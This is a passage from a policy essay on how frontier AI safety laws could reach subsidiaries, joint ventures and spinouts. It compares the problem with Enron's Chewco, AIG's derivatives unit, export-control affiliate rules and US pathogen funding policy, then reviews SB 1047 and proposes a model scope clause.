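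The committee's express power to halt applies to releases, so it wouldn't cover a model that OpenAI kept for its own researchers. The committee also oversees development, and its power to require safeguards might let it restrict a training run or the internal use of a model, but the commitments don't state this explicitly.

The committee also needs to hear about problems in time. McCauley, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, said in testimony played at the Musk trial that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Under the commitments, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend its meetings and receive its information on safety and security. This gives him a source other than the chief executive, but a controlled company could still fail to tell OpenAI's board about a problem.

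OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft, so these commitments would not have let the committee order Microsoft to end the Bing test in India. The committee could have withheld GPT-4 until Microsoft agreed to wait for the joint board's approval. After handing over the model, OpenAI would have needed a contractual right to suspend Microsoft's use of it, and someone in India would have had to tell OpenAI that the test had begun.

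## How finance, export control and biology dealt with activity moved out of scope

Regulators outside AI have dealt for decades with activities that ended up in a company or laboratory their rules didn't reach. Enron left the debts of certain partnerships out of its accounts. A subsidiary of the insurer AIG made promises that nearly bankrupted the whole group. Foreign companies on American trade blacklists could buy through subsidiaries the lists didn't name. Federal rules on dangerous pathogen research applied mainly to laboratories that took federal money. The authorities later rewrote the rules in all four areas, but each new rule still left something out.

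### Enron and the 3% rule

A company normally has to include the businesses it controls in its own accounts, a practice called consolidation. In the 1990s, American accounting practice made an exception for special-purpose entities, companies or partnerships that exist to do one narrow job. Many were harmless. The Cato Institute describes how a lender can transfer its loans to such an entity, which then sells investors securities backed by the borrowers' repayments.

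Enron, an energy trading company, used special-purpose entities to keep debt out of its accounts. After the scandal broke in October 2001, its board asked three directors, two of them new, to investigate. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) explained in *Report of Investigation* that a company could leave an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk throughout.

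Suppose an outside investor put $3 million into an entity with $100 million of assets, and a bank lent it the other $97 million under a guarantee from Enron. If the investor controlled the entity, Enron could leave the $97 million debt out of its accounts, even though Enron would have to repay the bank if the assets became worthless. If the investor put in only $2.9 million, Enron would have to include all the debt in its accounts.

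Enron's trouble with this rule began with an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, each put in $250 million in 1993 and controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron didn't consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS for $383 million, but without a new partner it would have had to put JEDI's debts in its own accounts.

Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, offered to manage the new partner, Chewco. Lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow, took the job instead because he was junior enough for Enron to avoid the disclosure.

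Kopper and Enron couldn't find an outside investor. Chewco borrowed $240 million from Barclays Bank with Enron's guarantee, and took a $132 million advance from JEDI itself. The remaining $11.5 million, almost exactly 3% of the total, was to come from equity. Kopper put in about $125,000. Barclays supplied the rest, under documents that let the bank describe the money as a loan while Enron described it as equity. But Barclays wanted security, so JEDI wired $6.6 million into reserve accounts that the bank could draw on. As a result, at most $4.9 million of the equity was at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital.

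Chewco had failed the test on the day the deal closed, and JEDI's exemption depended on Chewco's. Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001. Including the two partnerships added between $561 million and $711 million of debt to each year from 1997 to 2000 and removed $405 million of profit, about 15% of what Enron had reported for those four years. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later, but Chewco was only one of its problems, and Powers and colleagues did not investigate what had caused the bankruptcy.

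Nobody corrected the shortfall for four years, although the deal's documents showed it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, reviewed the transaction in 1997. Andersen's chief executive later said the audit team had apparently not received critical information about Chewco, according to Oil and Gas Investor. Enron and Andersen re-examined Chewco only in autumn 2001, after losses from Fastow's other partnerships had led the federal securities regulator to get involved.

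Obeying the 3% rule would not have improved matters much. With another $6.6 million of outside money at risk and an independent owner in charge, Enron could properly have left more than half a billion dollars of debt out of its accounts.

### Who directs the entity and who bears its losses

In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, replaced the 3% test for most such entities. A company had to consolidate an entity with too little independent equity if the company would absorb most of the entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected gains. In the $100 million example, Enron had guaranteed the debt, so under the new rule it would probably have to consolidate the entity even if the outside investor tripled its stake.

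Some banks kept investment vehicles out of their accounts because outside investors would take most of the expected losses, as predicted by a financial model. But the banks remained exposed to a much larger loss that was very unlikely according to the model. In December 2007, after lenders had stopped funding such vehicles, Citigroup took $49 billion of their assets onto its own balance sheet.

The board changed the test again in 2009, and the new test sets no fixed percentage thresholds. A company now consolidates such an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and also stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant to the entity.

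This test still leaves out an entity that two unrelated owners control jointly, because neither directs it alone. Enron left JEDI out of its accounts for the same reason before Chewco existed, and both owners of the fictional joint venture J could do the same with J today.

An AI law could borrow the first half of the accounting test, about who directs the important work. The second half, based on P's own losses, would work badly. A dangerous model mostly harms people outside P, so the test would greatly understate how much depends on P's decisions. Consolidation is also much easier in accounting, where adding S's debts to P's takes only a calculation. Including S's model in P's safety framework does nothing until somebody tests the model.

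### The AIG subsidiary and its many supervisors

AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) was a subsidiary of American International Group, one of the world's largest insurers. It traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a loan. Its former head, Joseph Cassano, testified that it was active in more than 25 countries (*Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, 2010).

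AIGFP's most dangerous product was the credit default swap. One side pays a regular fee, and the other promises to cover the loss if a borrower doesn't repay. A bank might pay $1 million a year to protect $1 billion of mortgage securities. An insurer making the same promise in an ordinary policy would have had to hold reserves against it. Congress had exempted most swaps from regulation in 2000, and AIGFP held very little in reserve for its own. Banks trusted the promise because AIG guaranteed AIGFP's debts and had an excellent credit rating.

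By the end of 2007 the swaps covered about $527 billion of debt. The worst losses came from the roughly $78 billion that protected complicated securities, many backed by mortgages. As those securities fell in price, the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral, and a cut in AIG's credit rating would require still more. Rating agencies cut it on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake. The government's commitments later reached about $182 billion, but it eventually recovered the money and made a profit.

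The U.S. Treasury counted regulators in 20 states and more than 130 foreign governments that supervised AIG's insurance businesses. The state regulators were responsible for the insurers and had no authority over AIGFP. The exception was the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, which normally supervised savings banks but became the supervisor of AIG's holding company in 2000 because AIG had bought a small savings bank. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010, while AIG as a whole had about $1 trillion before the crisis.

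Buying the bank had let AIG choose its main regulator, according to Senate testimony published by Insurance Journal (2009). The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) replied that AIGFP had been in business long before the agency became involved. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that AIG created the subsidiary to escape other supervisors, but it doesn't explain why the agency missed the danger for most of the next eight years. Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* reported that the agency's acting director, Scott Polakoff, told the Senate it should accept some responsibility and had not fully assessed how exposed the swaps were to a fall in the market.

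AIG's own controls were weak too. Its chief risk officer testified that business units were responsible for the risks they took and that his department was there to assist (Lewis, 2010). Joseph St. Denis, an accountant AIG had hired to improve AIGFP's bookkeeping, resigned in 2007 and later told Congress that Cassano had kept him away from valuing the swaps for fear that he would "pollute the process". AIG's auditor found a "material weakness" in its controls over the swaps, and in March 2008, long after AIGFP had sold the contracts, the Office of Thrift Supervision raised serious concerns in a letter, according to Claims Journal (2008).

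AIG's life insurers also contributed to its troubles, so the usual story, in which one rogue subsidiary sank a group of healthy insurers, is a little too simple. In August 2008 Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the New York Fed, listed six worries about AIG. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that the first was investment losses, mainly from lending out securities, and the second was the swaps. AIG's life insurers had run much of the lending programme. In testimony published in Insurance Journal, New York's insurance superintendent said that the government rescued AIG because of AIGFP and not because of the insurers, but the superintendent's own department supervised some of them.

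### Supervising the whole group

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and moved its oversight of holding companies to the Federal Reserve. The Act also created a council of regulators that can put a financial company under the Fed's supervision, even if it owns no bank, when its failure or activities could threaten the financial system. The Fed can then look at the whole group. An anti-avoidance clause covers companies that organise themselves to escape this supervision. A separate part of the Act regulates swaps directly, so a company can't avoid those rules just by selling swaps from an unusual subsidiary.

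The council used its power on AIG and three other companies. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision to supervise it, partly because the council hadn't considered what supervision would cost MetLife. The council then released the other three, including AIG in 2017, and by the end of 2018 no company remained under this kind of supervision. AIG had become much smaller, so releasing it may have been reasonable, but a power that depends on a council's judgement can fall out of use without Congress changing the law.

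The EU avoids the split supervision that AIG had where the AI Office is the only supervisor of both a group's AI model and its AI system. But the Office of Thrift Supervision had clear responsibility for AIG, and this did not help because its expertise was in savings banks. The AI Office would also need enough staff who understand frontier models.

An AI supervisor would also get less warning. AIG's trading partners watched market prices and demanded cash, which gradually exposed the problem from 2007. P receives no similar demands when a model inside Team T becomes more dangerous. AIG was also certain to suffer from its subsidiary's mistakes because it had guaranteed AIGFP's promises, whereas P has given no such guarantee for S.

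### Export controls and the 50% line

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. For years BIS treated a listed company and its subsidiaries as legally distinct. An exporter could often sell to an unlisted subsidiary without a licence, provided the exporter had no reason to think the goods would go on to a listed company.

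Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) describes this as a loophole that let foreign companies get around the restrictions. There was no single scandal like Enron's, but Kharon (2025), a firm that researches sanctions risks, describes a longstanding concern at BIS about unlisted affiliates of blacklisted companies.

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Kelley Drye's *White House Issues 1-Year Suspension for BIS 50% Rule Beginning November 10th* (2025) notes that BIS modelled this affiliates rule on a Treasury Department sanctions rule. The affiliates rule counts indirect ownership and the combined ownership of several listed parties, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

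Suppose two companies on an export restriction list own 30% and 25% of a Malaysian chip-packaging company that isn't on any list itself. Because they own 55% together, an American exporter has to treat the Malaysian company as restricted. The rule is based on combined ownership rather than control, so it applies even though neither shareholder has a majority, and even if they have never spoken to each other.

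If the first shareholder sold six percentage points to a friendly investor, the total would fall to 49% and the automatic restriction would no longer apply, even if the company's managers, customers and machines all stayed the same.

Exporters can apply the Treasury's method with simple arithmetic, but it can produce odd results when ownership runs through several layers of companies. If a listed party owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C is restricted, although the listed party's economic share of C is only 25%. If the listed party instead owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C, then C is not restricted, although the listed party's share is nearly twice as large.

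BIS also addressed hidden ownership. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, an exporter who knows that a buyer has a listed owner, but can't find out how much it owns, has to get a licence before selling. Hiding the percentage therefore doesn't help the buyer, but an exporter could still fail to discover that there is a listed owner at all.

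### A rule in force for six weeks

BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025, only six weeks after it began, as part of a trade deal between the United States and China. In exchange, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths and related goods, according to the National Law Review (2025).

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), so the rule was still not in force in early December 2026. On 9 November, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates suggest that the rule's return now depends more on trade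 talks than on how well it would stop evasion. Kharon notes that BIS has continued to pursue shell structures and front companies in the meantime.

Even if the affiliates rule came back, it would miss some subsidiaries' access to AI. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to China's military. That list restricts what the Pentagon can buy, but the affiliates rule extends other lists. A subsidiary's parent could therefore be on the Pentagon's list without the rule's 50% ownership threshold applying. The Atlantic Council recommends expanding the rule. To reach these subsidiaries, the expansion would have to include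 adding their parents to a list the rule covers.

BIS took a different approach to computing power in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. This rule also depends on a judgement about how much computing is "significant".

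Export controls restrict what American sellers can sell, so they can cover the Malaysian company without settling which of its two shareholders is responsible for it. An AI safety law wouldn't have this advantage, because someone has to be responsible for testing a model. Adding together two owners' stakes of 30% and 25% could establish that their venture was large enough to regulate, but the law would still have to specify who must write the framework.

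### Pathogen research and federal money

Some biologists make a virus or bacterium more infectious, deadlier or harder to treat, usually to learn how to defend against natural outbreaks. The United States has mostly overseen this work through research grants. A federal agency can attach safety conditions to its grants without a new law from Congress.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set up reviews for two categories of risky research, and the more dangerous category needed approval at a high level of the funding agency. The policy addressed private funding separately if the institution receiving it also had federal funding, and offered only voluntary guidance to organisations with no federal funding.

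The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally didn't cover privately funded research outside the Federal Select Agent Program. That programme controls who may possess, use or transfer certain listed germs and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. A company that paid for its own research could therefore modify an unlisted germ without the federal review that a university grant would have required.

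The government had written this gap into the policy. A dispute in 2022 had shown how it could arise even at a university with federal grants. Researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron coronavirus variant with an early strain of the virus, and the hybrid killed eight of ten infected mice. The federal institute that funds much of this research complained that the team hadn't told it about the experiments. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to report them.

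The 2024 policy was supposed to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which called for a replacement within 120 days. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding within 180 days, including a proposal for any legislation it needed.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out more than 14 months later, in July 2026. It bans federal money for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body must review any proposal that might meet that definition. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set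 up their own review committees.

The new policy reaches further into private work at institutions that receive federal life-science money. These institutions have to check all their life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report the risky private work to their main federal funder every year. If they break the rules, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Boston University would now have to report such an experiment if it met the definitions.

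But the U.S. Government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, and warned that failing to do so might affect their chances of getting federal money later. A company that never wants a grant can ignore the warning. According to a footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new statute, and a group of agencies was still to explore measures for privately funded research.

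The policy may also let a funded organisation move its risky work to an affiliate. It defines a research institution as a legal entity that conducts life-science research, and it doesn't mention affiliates. A biotechnology company with a federal grant could therefore argue that a sister company without one has no duty to report. The executive order partly addresses this by requiring agencies to make recipients certify that they don't "operate, participate in, or fund" certain dangerous research abroad. Paying a sister company to do that research could breach the certification, whichever company ran the laboratory.

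The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University had proposed a simpler change, asking Congress to apply the 2024 policy to privately funded work as well. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* concluded that this would take either new regulations under existing powers or a new law. A newer policy on screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences has the same gap. It covers federally funded science and leaves everyone else to Congress, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out.

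It is hard to know how much dangerous research the funding rule misses, partly because private laboratories without federal money generally don't have to report it. These laboratories may do little of it, since the federal government is a major funder of basic research and companies have little commercial reason to make most germs more dangerous.

In AI, by contrast, private companies pay for most frontier training, so a rule tied to research grants would miss nearly all of it. A large training run is also harder to hide than an experiment in a small laboratory.

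The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit designing a new biological agent entirely on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Using an AI model to design a dangerous virus would therefore fall outside this policy until a federally funded laboratory planned to make the virus, although the model's developer might have duties under AI law.

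### Deliberate avoidance and poor supervision

Enron deliberately structured Chewco to stay outside a rule and keep debt out of its accounts. The rule allowed this if Enron met the conditions, but Chewco didn't meet them. Someone with access to the Barclays documents could have caught this under the rule's existing wording by adding up the cash. Powers and colleagues couldn't determine whether the cause was carelessness or people putting their own interests first. Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million from an investment of $125,000, and Kopper and Fastow later pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges.

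The AIGFP case was mainly a failure of supervision. The Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the whole group but didn't understand its most dangerous business. Widening the agency's authority in 2005 would have achieved little without people who could value the swaps.

Motives vary more in export control. The Atlantic Council describes an Israeli spyware company, QuaDream, that set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. Other subsidiaries exist for ordinary reasons, such as local sales. BIS's 50% ownership threshold treats them all alike, which is sensible because an exporter can't be expected to know why a foreign company was founded. In pathogen research, a private laboratory that has never applied for a grant falls outside the rules because the government chose a boundary it could enforce without Congress, not because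 the laboratory avoided them.

An anti-avoidance clause might have covered QuaDream's subsidiary and perhaps a version of Chewco that met the 3% rule, but it would not have covered AIGFP or an ordinary private laboratory. An AI law that relied on such a clause would have the same weakness.

### Fixed ownership lines and tests of control

A fixed threshold is easy to apply and lets honest companies know whether a rule covers them, but others can use it to work out how to stay outside the rule. Chewco's planners aimed for the 3% outside equity that would keep it off Enron's books, and a blacklisted shareholder can sell down to 49% to take a company outside a 50% ownership rule.

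Tests of practical control are harder to plan around because they depend on how the parties behave, but someone has to collect the evidence and defend a judgement about it. A court overturned the council of regulators' decision on MetLife. Biology has had similar difficulty with rules that depend on judgement. Gillum and Vogel studied a workshop of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who found the 2024 policy's language ambiguous. The 2026 policy relies even more on judgement, because it replaces the list-based approach with one based on risk. Even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that its wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

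A control test does not always cover more than a fixed line, as P's units show. Team T is part of P, so neither test matters for it.

| Unit | Does P own at least 50%? | Does P direct the important work? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary S | Yes | Yes, if P uses its power as owner |
| Joint venture J | Yes, exactly 50% | Perhaps not, if both owners must agree |
| Spinout X | No, 19% | Yes, if a contract gives P that power |

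The fixed line covers J without any argument about shared control, but P could escape it by selling a single share. The control test could cover X, which the fixed line misses. S formally falls under both, but if P left S's managers alone, P could argue that it doesn't direct their work. A control test should therefore ask what P has the power to do, as the accounting rule does, because a test of what P has actually done would give P a reason not to supervise S.

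The work a control test takes also depends on how many companies someone has to examine. A large exporter may have thousands of foreign customers and can't study each one's contracts and board minutes, so BIS needed a rule that a sales department could apply. Only a few corporate groups train frontier models, so a regulator could examine each one closely if it had staff who understood the work and the power to see the groups' contracts.

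## Writing and checking a scope clause

The small number of frontier AI companies is also central to the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, who count five to ten in the United States. They want the law to impose duties on any company that spends enough on advanced AI research. Those duties would cover all of the company's risky work, whichever model it involved.

### Why regulate the company

Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build models. The developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this. Rules about testing and releasing models would not cover these failures.

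Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a very capable AI agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. A law that applied only to the capable model could leave out the risk of combining the two.

Some writers compare AI developers to banks. A pill doesn't normally become riskier because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug. A bank's safe product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's own processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks because they constantly change their models and the systems around them. A law could require a developer to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, without anyone having to decide whether the latest update counted as a new model.

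Under the paper's illustrative trigger, the law would cover a developer that spent $1 billion in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The fictional company P spends about $4 billion a year, so the law would cover P and everything its Team T does. The paper also considers a mixed version, in which training a single model with 10²⁶ operations would bring the whole company under the rules. It raises the concern that if dangerous capabilities were the trigger, a developer could avoid the law by not looking for them.

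The objection that worries them most is that dangerous capabilities might become cheap enough for companies far below the threshold to build. They think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Spinout X is already a small example of this problem. If a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, X's 3×10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, far less than $1 billion.

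### Could a company split its spending?

The sample definition applies to an "individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates. P could split its $4 billion in spending among five subsidiaries, at $800 million each, and none would reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with such manoeuvres. Besides veil piercing, which requires misuse of the corporate form, they point to techniques from bankruptcy, labour and banking law. These techniques vary widely in how much they would help.

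In a bankruptcy, a court can sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies and pay all their creditors from the pool, which lawyers call substantive consolidation. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *In re Owens Corning* (2005), in which an appeals court refused to do this. Banks had lent money to a maker of building materials, relying on guarantees from its subsidiaries, and pooling would have made those guarantees worthless. The court required proof that the companies had ignored their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or that their affairs had become so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. Five subsidiaries with tidy accounts would meet neither condition. Consolidation also only decides how creditors get paid, so it wouldn't make P test a model.

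Labour law's integrated-enterprise test is much closer to what an AI law needs. It treats several companies as one employer if they have interrelated operations, common management, common ownership and central control of labour relations. In the 1965 case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a radio station's own receipts were too low for the federal labour board to take up its disputes, but the Supreme Court counted the receipts of the station's whole group. P's five subsidiaries pose almost the same problem. But a subsidiary that has its own managers and does its own hiring might fail much of the test, and may be the kind that most needs outside review.

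Banking law has the broadest test of control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, if it controls the choice of most directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence over the bank's management. Both equal owners of joint venture J would control it under this test. P's 19% stake in X is below the 25% threshold, but the Federal Reserve would also consider matters such as P's seats on X's board and the business the two did together. A regulator can apply this test before anything goes wrong. However, Congress wrote it into a banking statute, so an AI law would need its own version.

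Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that avoidance by so few firms would be particularly obvious. They are surely right about five identical subsidiaries, but avoidance could be harder to recognise if P spent $900 million on research in its own name, bought $900 million of chips through a data-centre company it half owned with an investment fund, and paid an independent laboratory $900 million to develop new training methods. The press would probably report all three, but P could give a sound commercial reason for each.

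A regulator who suspected avoidance would have to prove it, mostly from internal documents. Plaintiff Magazine's *Using the Single-Enterprise Doctrine to hold sister corporations liable* lists signs that can justify treating sister companies as one business, including ignoring legal formalities, failing to deal at arm's length, and putting the assets in one company and the debts in another. Outsiders can't see most of that. With only a few firms to watch, a regulator would easily notice an unusual structure but would still have trouble showing why the company chose it. If a law added up the spending of affiliates, as the state laws already do with revenue, the regulator wouldn't have to prove the motive.

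### Four ways to attach the duty

A drafter could bind the whole corporate group, bind whoever controls the work, or attach the duty to the model or to the computers that train it.

Binding the group is the simplest choice. It covers subsidiary S, and it would still cover Team T if P moved the team into a new company next month. It also applies to subsidiaries that have nothing to do with AI, but a duty about frontier models requires almost nothing of them. The main weakness is at the edge of the group, because X is outside it and J is inside only if half ownership counts as control.

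A duty on whoever controls the work can reach further. It would apply to P if a contract let P choose X's experiments, and to both owners of J if they ran its research together. It is harder to enforce because such contracts are usually private.

A duty attached to a model stays with the weights when they change owners. California's vetoed SB 1047 relied heavily on this approach. The bill, copied in AGORA, a public library of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The model's "derivatives" were copies, lightly fine-tuned versions and versions combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop these from causing catastrophes too. Fine-tuning a covered model with 3×10²⁵ operations or more, at a cost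 above $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

X performed 3×10²⁵ operations. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models, and P's original model, which took 9×10²⁵ operations, was not one. The bill would therefore not have covered X unless a regulator added the two companies' operations together. A rule about derivatives would also fail to cover X if its staff used what they had learned at P to train a new model from scratch.

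SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their largest customers, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's training. These duties would have applied to J's supplier whoever owned J. They would not have applied to P when it trained T's model on its own chips, because they arose only when a customer used the cluster.

A developer could also do a large run on hardware below the bill's threshold for a cluster, which was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ in a number format that developers often use for training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them. J could complete its run on 50,000 rented chips in less than four months. But the chip is faster in less precise formats, and the bill didn't specify a format, so J's supplier and the state could have disagreed about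 whether those 50,000 chips counted as a cluster.

Even with a clear definition, the supplier would know how many chips J used but not what J's model could do. Computing records are a good way to find a project, but the company that trains the model is much better placed to test it.

### The clause on corporate formalities in SB 1047

SB 1047 also contained an anti-avoidance clause. In certain cases, courts would have had to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so that the state could collect the full amount from any of them.

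The bill went through twelve versions, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The clause appears in the version of 16 April 2024 (California Legislature, *SB 1047*, 2024). That version changed the clause's letter from (d) to (c), which suggests that it was in the bill even earlier. The clause was still in the final text (California Legislature, *SB 1047*), which the governor vetoed on 29 September (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024).

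Legislators narrowed the clause between April and the final text. The April version required a court to find that someone had designed the corporate structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and that the structure would frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties. The final text required the affiliated companies themselves to have taken the steps to avoid liability, and the obstruction to result from those steps. Legislators also added damages to the remedies that a structure might frustrate, and limited the whole clause to what other law allowed.

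Requiring a link between the steps and the obstruction could have changed the outcome of a case. Suppose P gave S little money for ordinary business reasons and separately restructured the group in a failed attempt to avoid liability. Under the April wording, a court could have found both conditions met and made P pay. Under the final wording, P could reply that S's lack of money had nothing to do with the failed restructuring.

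The clause would still have gone further than ordinary California law. Epps & Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* explains that a court can hold a sister company liable only by going through the common owner. The court must first disregard the separation between the company that owes the money and its owner, then the separation between the owner and the sister company. The person suing must show control, misuse of the structure and an unfair result, and ordinary coordination between the companies is not enough. SB 1047's clause named affiliated entities directly, so a court could probably have reached a sister company without going through the owner.

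However, the clause concerned who would pay after a violation. It would not have required P to write a framework for S or to test S's model. It also depended on motive, so it would not have applied if P had founded S to hire researchers abroad.

The clause would have mattered most after a very large accident. At $2 per chip-hour, S's training run cost about $280 million, and SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first harmful violation at 10% of the computing cost, or about $28 million. S, which is worth $100 million, could have paid that itself, but if damages had run into the billions, the state would have wanted to hold P liable. California passed SB 53 instead, and the detailed summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that law, *SB 53* (2025), lists no similar clause.

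### A model clause

The best parts of these approaches can be combined fairly easily. The company that trains a model should have the main duty, because it is best placed to run the tests. Its controllers should have to make sure it does so. A clause for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could read as follows.

1. A company that trains a frontier model must apply a published safety framework to it from the start of training, even if outsiders never use the model. The company is responsible for all its teams, whatever their budgets or reporting lines.
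2. Every company that controls the developer must make sure that the developer complies. One framework may serve them all.
3. A company controls a developer if it has the power, alone or by agreement with other owners, to direct how the developer trains, tests or uses frontier models. The law presumes that a holder of at least 25% of the votes, directly or through other companies, has this power, unless the holder proves otherwise. A right only to stop unsafe work is not control.
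4. Companies that share control must agree before training starts which company will run the safety tests. Any of them may stop the work on safety grounds.
5. All training operations count towards the threshold, whichever company performed them. A company that adds at least 10²⁵ operations to an existing model is a developer of the result.
6. A company that transfers a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must give the recipient its operation count and its safety test results.

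A company's reasons for choosing its structure don't matter under the clause. The 25% presumption comes from banking law, and the 10²⁵ floor in the fifth paragraph is a judgement about how much extra training should matter.

| Unit | Developer | Who else must make sure it complies | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team T | P | Any company that controls P | P's safety staff may not know about the model |
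| Subsidiary S | S | P | P may adopt a framework for S and never check it |
| Joint venture J | J | P and the other owner | The owners may give the tests to a company that does them badly |
| Spinout X | X | Nobody, unless P has power over X's research | P's test results don't cover the training that X added |

The result for J differs most from current American law, under which J might have no framework. Each owner holds 50% of the votes, so the clause presumes that both have control, and they would struggle to prove that they couldn't direct J together. If either became worried during a training run, it could stop the run without the other's consent.

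X becomes a developer because it added more than 10²⁵ operations and brought the total to 1.2×10²⁶. A student who fine-tunes a frontier model for an afternoon is not covered by the clause. P's 19% stake creates no presumption of control, so a regulator would have to show that P had power over X's research, perhaps through a contract.

The floor that protects the student also creates a gap. If P's model had taken 9.5×10²⁵ operations and X had added 9×10²⁴, the total would be over the threshold, but X would be under the floor. P would have stopped below the threshold, so neither P nor X would count as the model's developer. Companies could also pass a model from one to the next, each adding less training than the floor. Lowering the floor would reduce the gap but cover more small companies.

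### Investors, small companies, paperwork and secrets

A pension fund with 30% of an AI company may have no influence over its research. Under the clause, it would have to prove this by producing its shareholder agreement and showing that it couldn't choose the research managers or decide which models to train. Some investors will dislike this, but they have the contracts and the regulator doesn't, and bank investors have faced a similar threshold for decades.

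A more serious worry is that investors might give up useful rights to look passive. An investor that could veto an unsafe release might surrender the veto if it counted as control. The third paragraph therefore excludes from its definition of control any right that only lets its holder stop unsafe work.

Small spinouts could object that they can't afford the duties of a large company. The 10²⁵ floor gives them some protection, since that much training costs about $14 million on the same assumptions about chips. X spent three times that, but the $10 million test in the earlier example of J would still add almost a quarter to X's training bill. P's test results should help, because X could concentrate on what its own training might have changed. The operation thresholds would also need to rise as chips became cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that critics of SB 1047 raised the same objection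 about small companies, and that legislators responded by adding the $100 million cost test.

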